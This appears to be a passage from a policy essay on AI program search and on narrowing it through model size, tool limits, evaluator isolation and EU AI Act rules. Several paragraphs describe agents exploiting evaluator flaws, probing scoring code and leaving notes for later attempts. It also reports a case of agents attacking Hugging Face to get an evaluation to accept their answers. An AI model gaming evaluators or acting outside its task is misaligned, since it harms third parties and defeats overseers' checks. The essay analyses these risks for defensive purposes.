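An exploit can appear without the model intending it. Suppose one candidate in a thousand exploits a flaw and gets an impossibly good score. A search that tests 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and a search that tests 5,000 has a 99% chance. The loop then uses that candidate as a parent. If the system also trains the model on the scores, the training makes similar candidates more likely.

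If the proposer only returns text, the damage it can cause is mostly limited to what the candidate can do when the evaluator runs it. The model has no access to the run and can't start another attempt by itself. It receives the result only if the surrounding code puts it in a later prompt, and an engineer decided beforehand what that prompt would contain.

A tool-using agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last, so it can probe the scoring code and leave notes for later attempts. If it has a network connection, it can also act on computers unrelated to the task. The evaluator scores only the program the agent finally submits, so harmful activity before then need not lower the score of a valid program.

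An AI agent trying to satisfy an evaluator can cause harm outside the evaluation. The research nonprofit METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face were mainly trying to get an automated evaluation to accept their answers. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) also reports this. The agents were working on cybersecurity tests, not program search, but the case is still relevant because a bounded task and an automatic evaluator did not keep their actions within the test.

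Vesper's design shows how much access an ordinary search may give its agents. Ishibashi and colleagues describe each agent as having unrestricted access to the files in its workspace. The workspaces are Git worktrees, separate working copies of the same project, which stop agents from overwriting each other's changes. They aren't a security barrier, because a program running in one can still open other files on the same computer. The shared database of earlier attempts helps the search, but is also a lasting memory that no single person is likely to read in full.

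EU law accounts for such differences mainly through the model. According to the European Commission, the AI Act has no separate category for agents, but a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it is classified as a systemic risk. However, the same model might be the proposer in both a text-only search and a search with agents, which are not equally dangerous.

### What would make the search narrow again

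Engineers can narrow a program search in several places, and each change has a cost.

A smaller proposer has fewer abilities that people could misuse, and with training it can match AlphaEvolve on some tasks. But it does worse on others and may need a training run for each problem.

A small model can still be general-purpose. As a rough test, the European Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, 2025). Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter for each token of training text. By that estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters passes the threshold after about two trillion tokens, and recent models of that size have often trained on many more.

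The law firm Freshfields points out that the test is only indicative. A model above the threshold is exempt if it can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, and one below it can still count as general if it is broadly competent. A proposer trained only to rewrite code would be hard to classify, because it would produce only code, but code can serve almost any purpose. It might also lack some of the outside knowledge that helps in these searches.

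Training an existing model on one evaluator, as TTT-Discover does, shifts the weights towards one problem, but nothing in the method removes the model's other abilities. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A $500 run on a model with 120 billion parameters uses far less than that.

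Restricting the proposer to text removes its tools but doesn't reduce its abilities. This can make the search less efficient, as OpenEvolve's weaker circle-packing result against Vesper suggests. One compromise is to let the agent run code without network access, access to the scoring code, or memory that persists between attempts. The agent could still fix its own mistakes but could no longer learn from earlier agents.

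The evaluation needs isolation even when the proposer returns only text. The evaluator can run each candidate in a new process with strict limits on time, memory and file access, and keep the correct answers where the candidate can't reach them. This takes engineering work, which Google's cloud service leaves to its customers. Isolation gets harder as tests become more realistic, because a scheduler eventually has to run on real machines and a kernel needs a real accelerator.

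The evaluator's feedback also affects how much the model can learn about the machine that runs the tests. A score between 0 and 1 with three decimal places carries at most 10 bits of information, so even 5,000 scores add up to only about six kilobytes, or roughly two pages of text. Error messages and detailed logs can carry far more, including private data from the machine. An engineer can limit what the model learns about the machine by sending back only scores, which applies Drexler's point about information at the boundaries. But error messages also help models correct their code, so a search without them would probably need more attempts.

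The last measure is to ship only the finished program, without the model, after someone has checked it. The program then can't adapt by itself, so when workloads change, someone has to run another search and check the new result. A company with one compiler rule can easily do that. A company that wants a different cache policy for every server might be tempted to automate the search and deploy the winners without review, which would again give a general model control over a running system.

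### What a narrow-only policy would have to decide

A government that wanted to permit only narrow AI would have to specify which kind of narrowness it meant. A rule about the model's abilities would allow AlphaTensor and forbid AlphaEvolve, even if both were searching for the same algorithm. A rule about the product would allow both, but would not limit the training of ever more capable general models. A rule about channels would treat AlphaEvolve's single calls differently from Vesper's agents. This seems to fit the risk of a system acting outside its task better than the other two rules, but it would not address theft or misuse of the model.

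If the rule is about abilities, the government also has to decide what to do with general models that already exist. It could allow them as proposers and forbid training stronger ones. Program search would keep much of its value, since FunSearch found its cap set with a 2023 code-writing model. Gains in training speed could no longer lead to a more capable Gemini. But companies would lose whatever stronger proposers might have found, and officials would have to check that nobody was secretly training one.

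Some narrow products help to build general models, though this is often not apparent from their code. The same kind of tiling rule that speeds up Gemini's training could speed up a weather forecast. A policy meant to slow general AI would have to control where companies use such code, or ban searches whose evaluator measures the training of a general model. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, because a company can time a single kernel without mentioning the model that will use it.

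The limits on tools also need a definition. Few people would call a model an agent because it gets one chance to fix a compiler error. A model that works unsupervised for an hour with a network connection is clearly different, and many systems fall between the two. A usable rule might specify whether the model can run commands, reach other computers or store information between attempts, since inspectors can check these more easily than they can measure autonomy.

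Responsibility is also divided, since one company may train the model, another may build the loop, and a customer may write the flawed evaluator. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that regulators have defined "AI model" much less carefully than "AI system", which makes it hard to assign separate duties to the providers of each. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. This exclusion might apply to a laboratory's newest and most capable proposer while it searches for ways to train its successor.

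An inspector can't tell from Magellan's 143 lines of code whether a general model, a small specialized one or an engineer wrote them. Enforcing a ban on code from general models would therefore depend on records of how companies developed their software.
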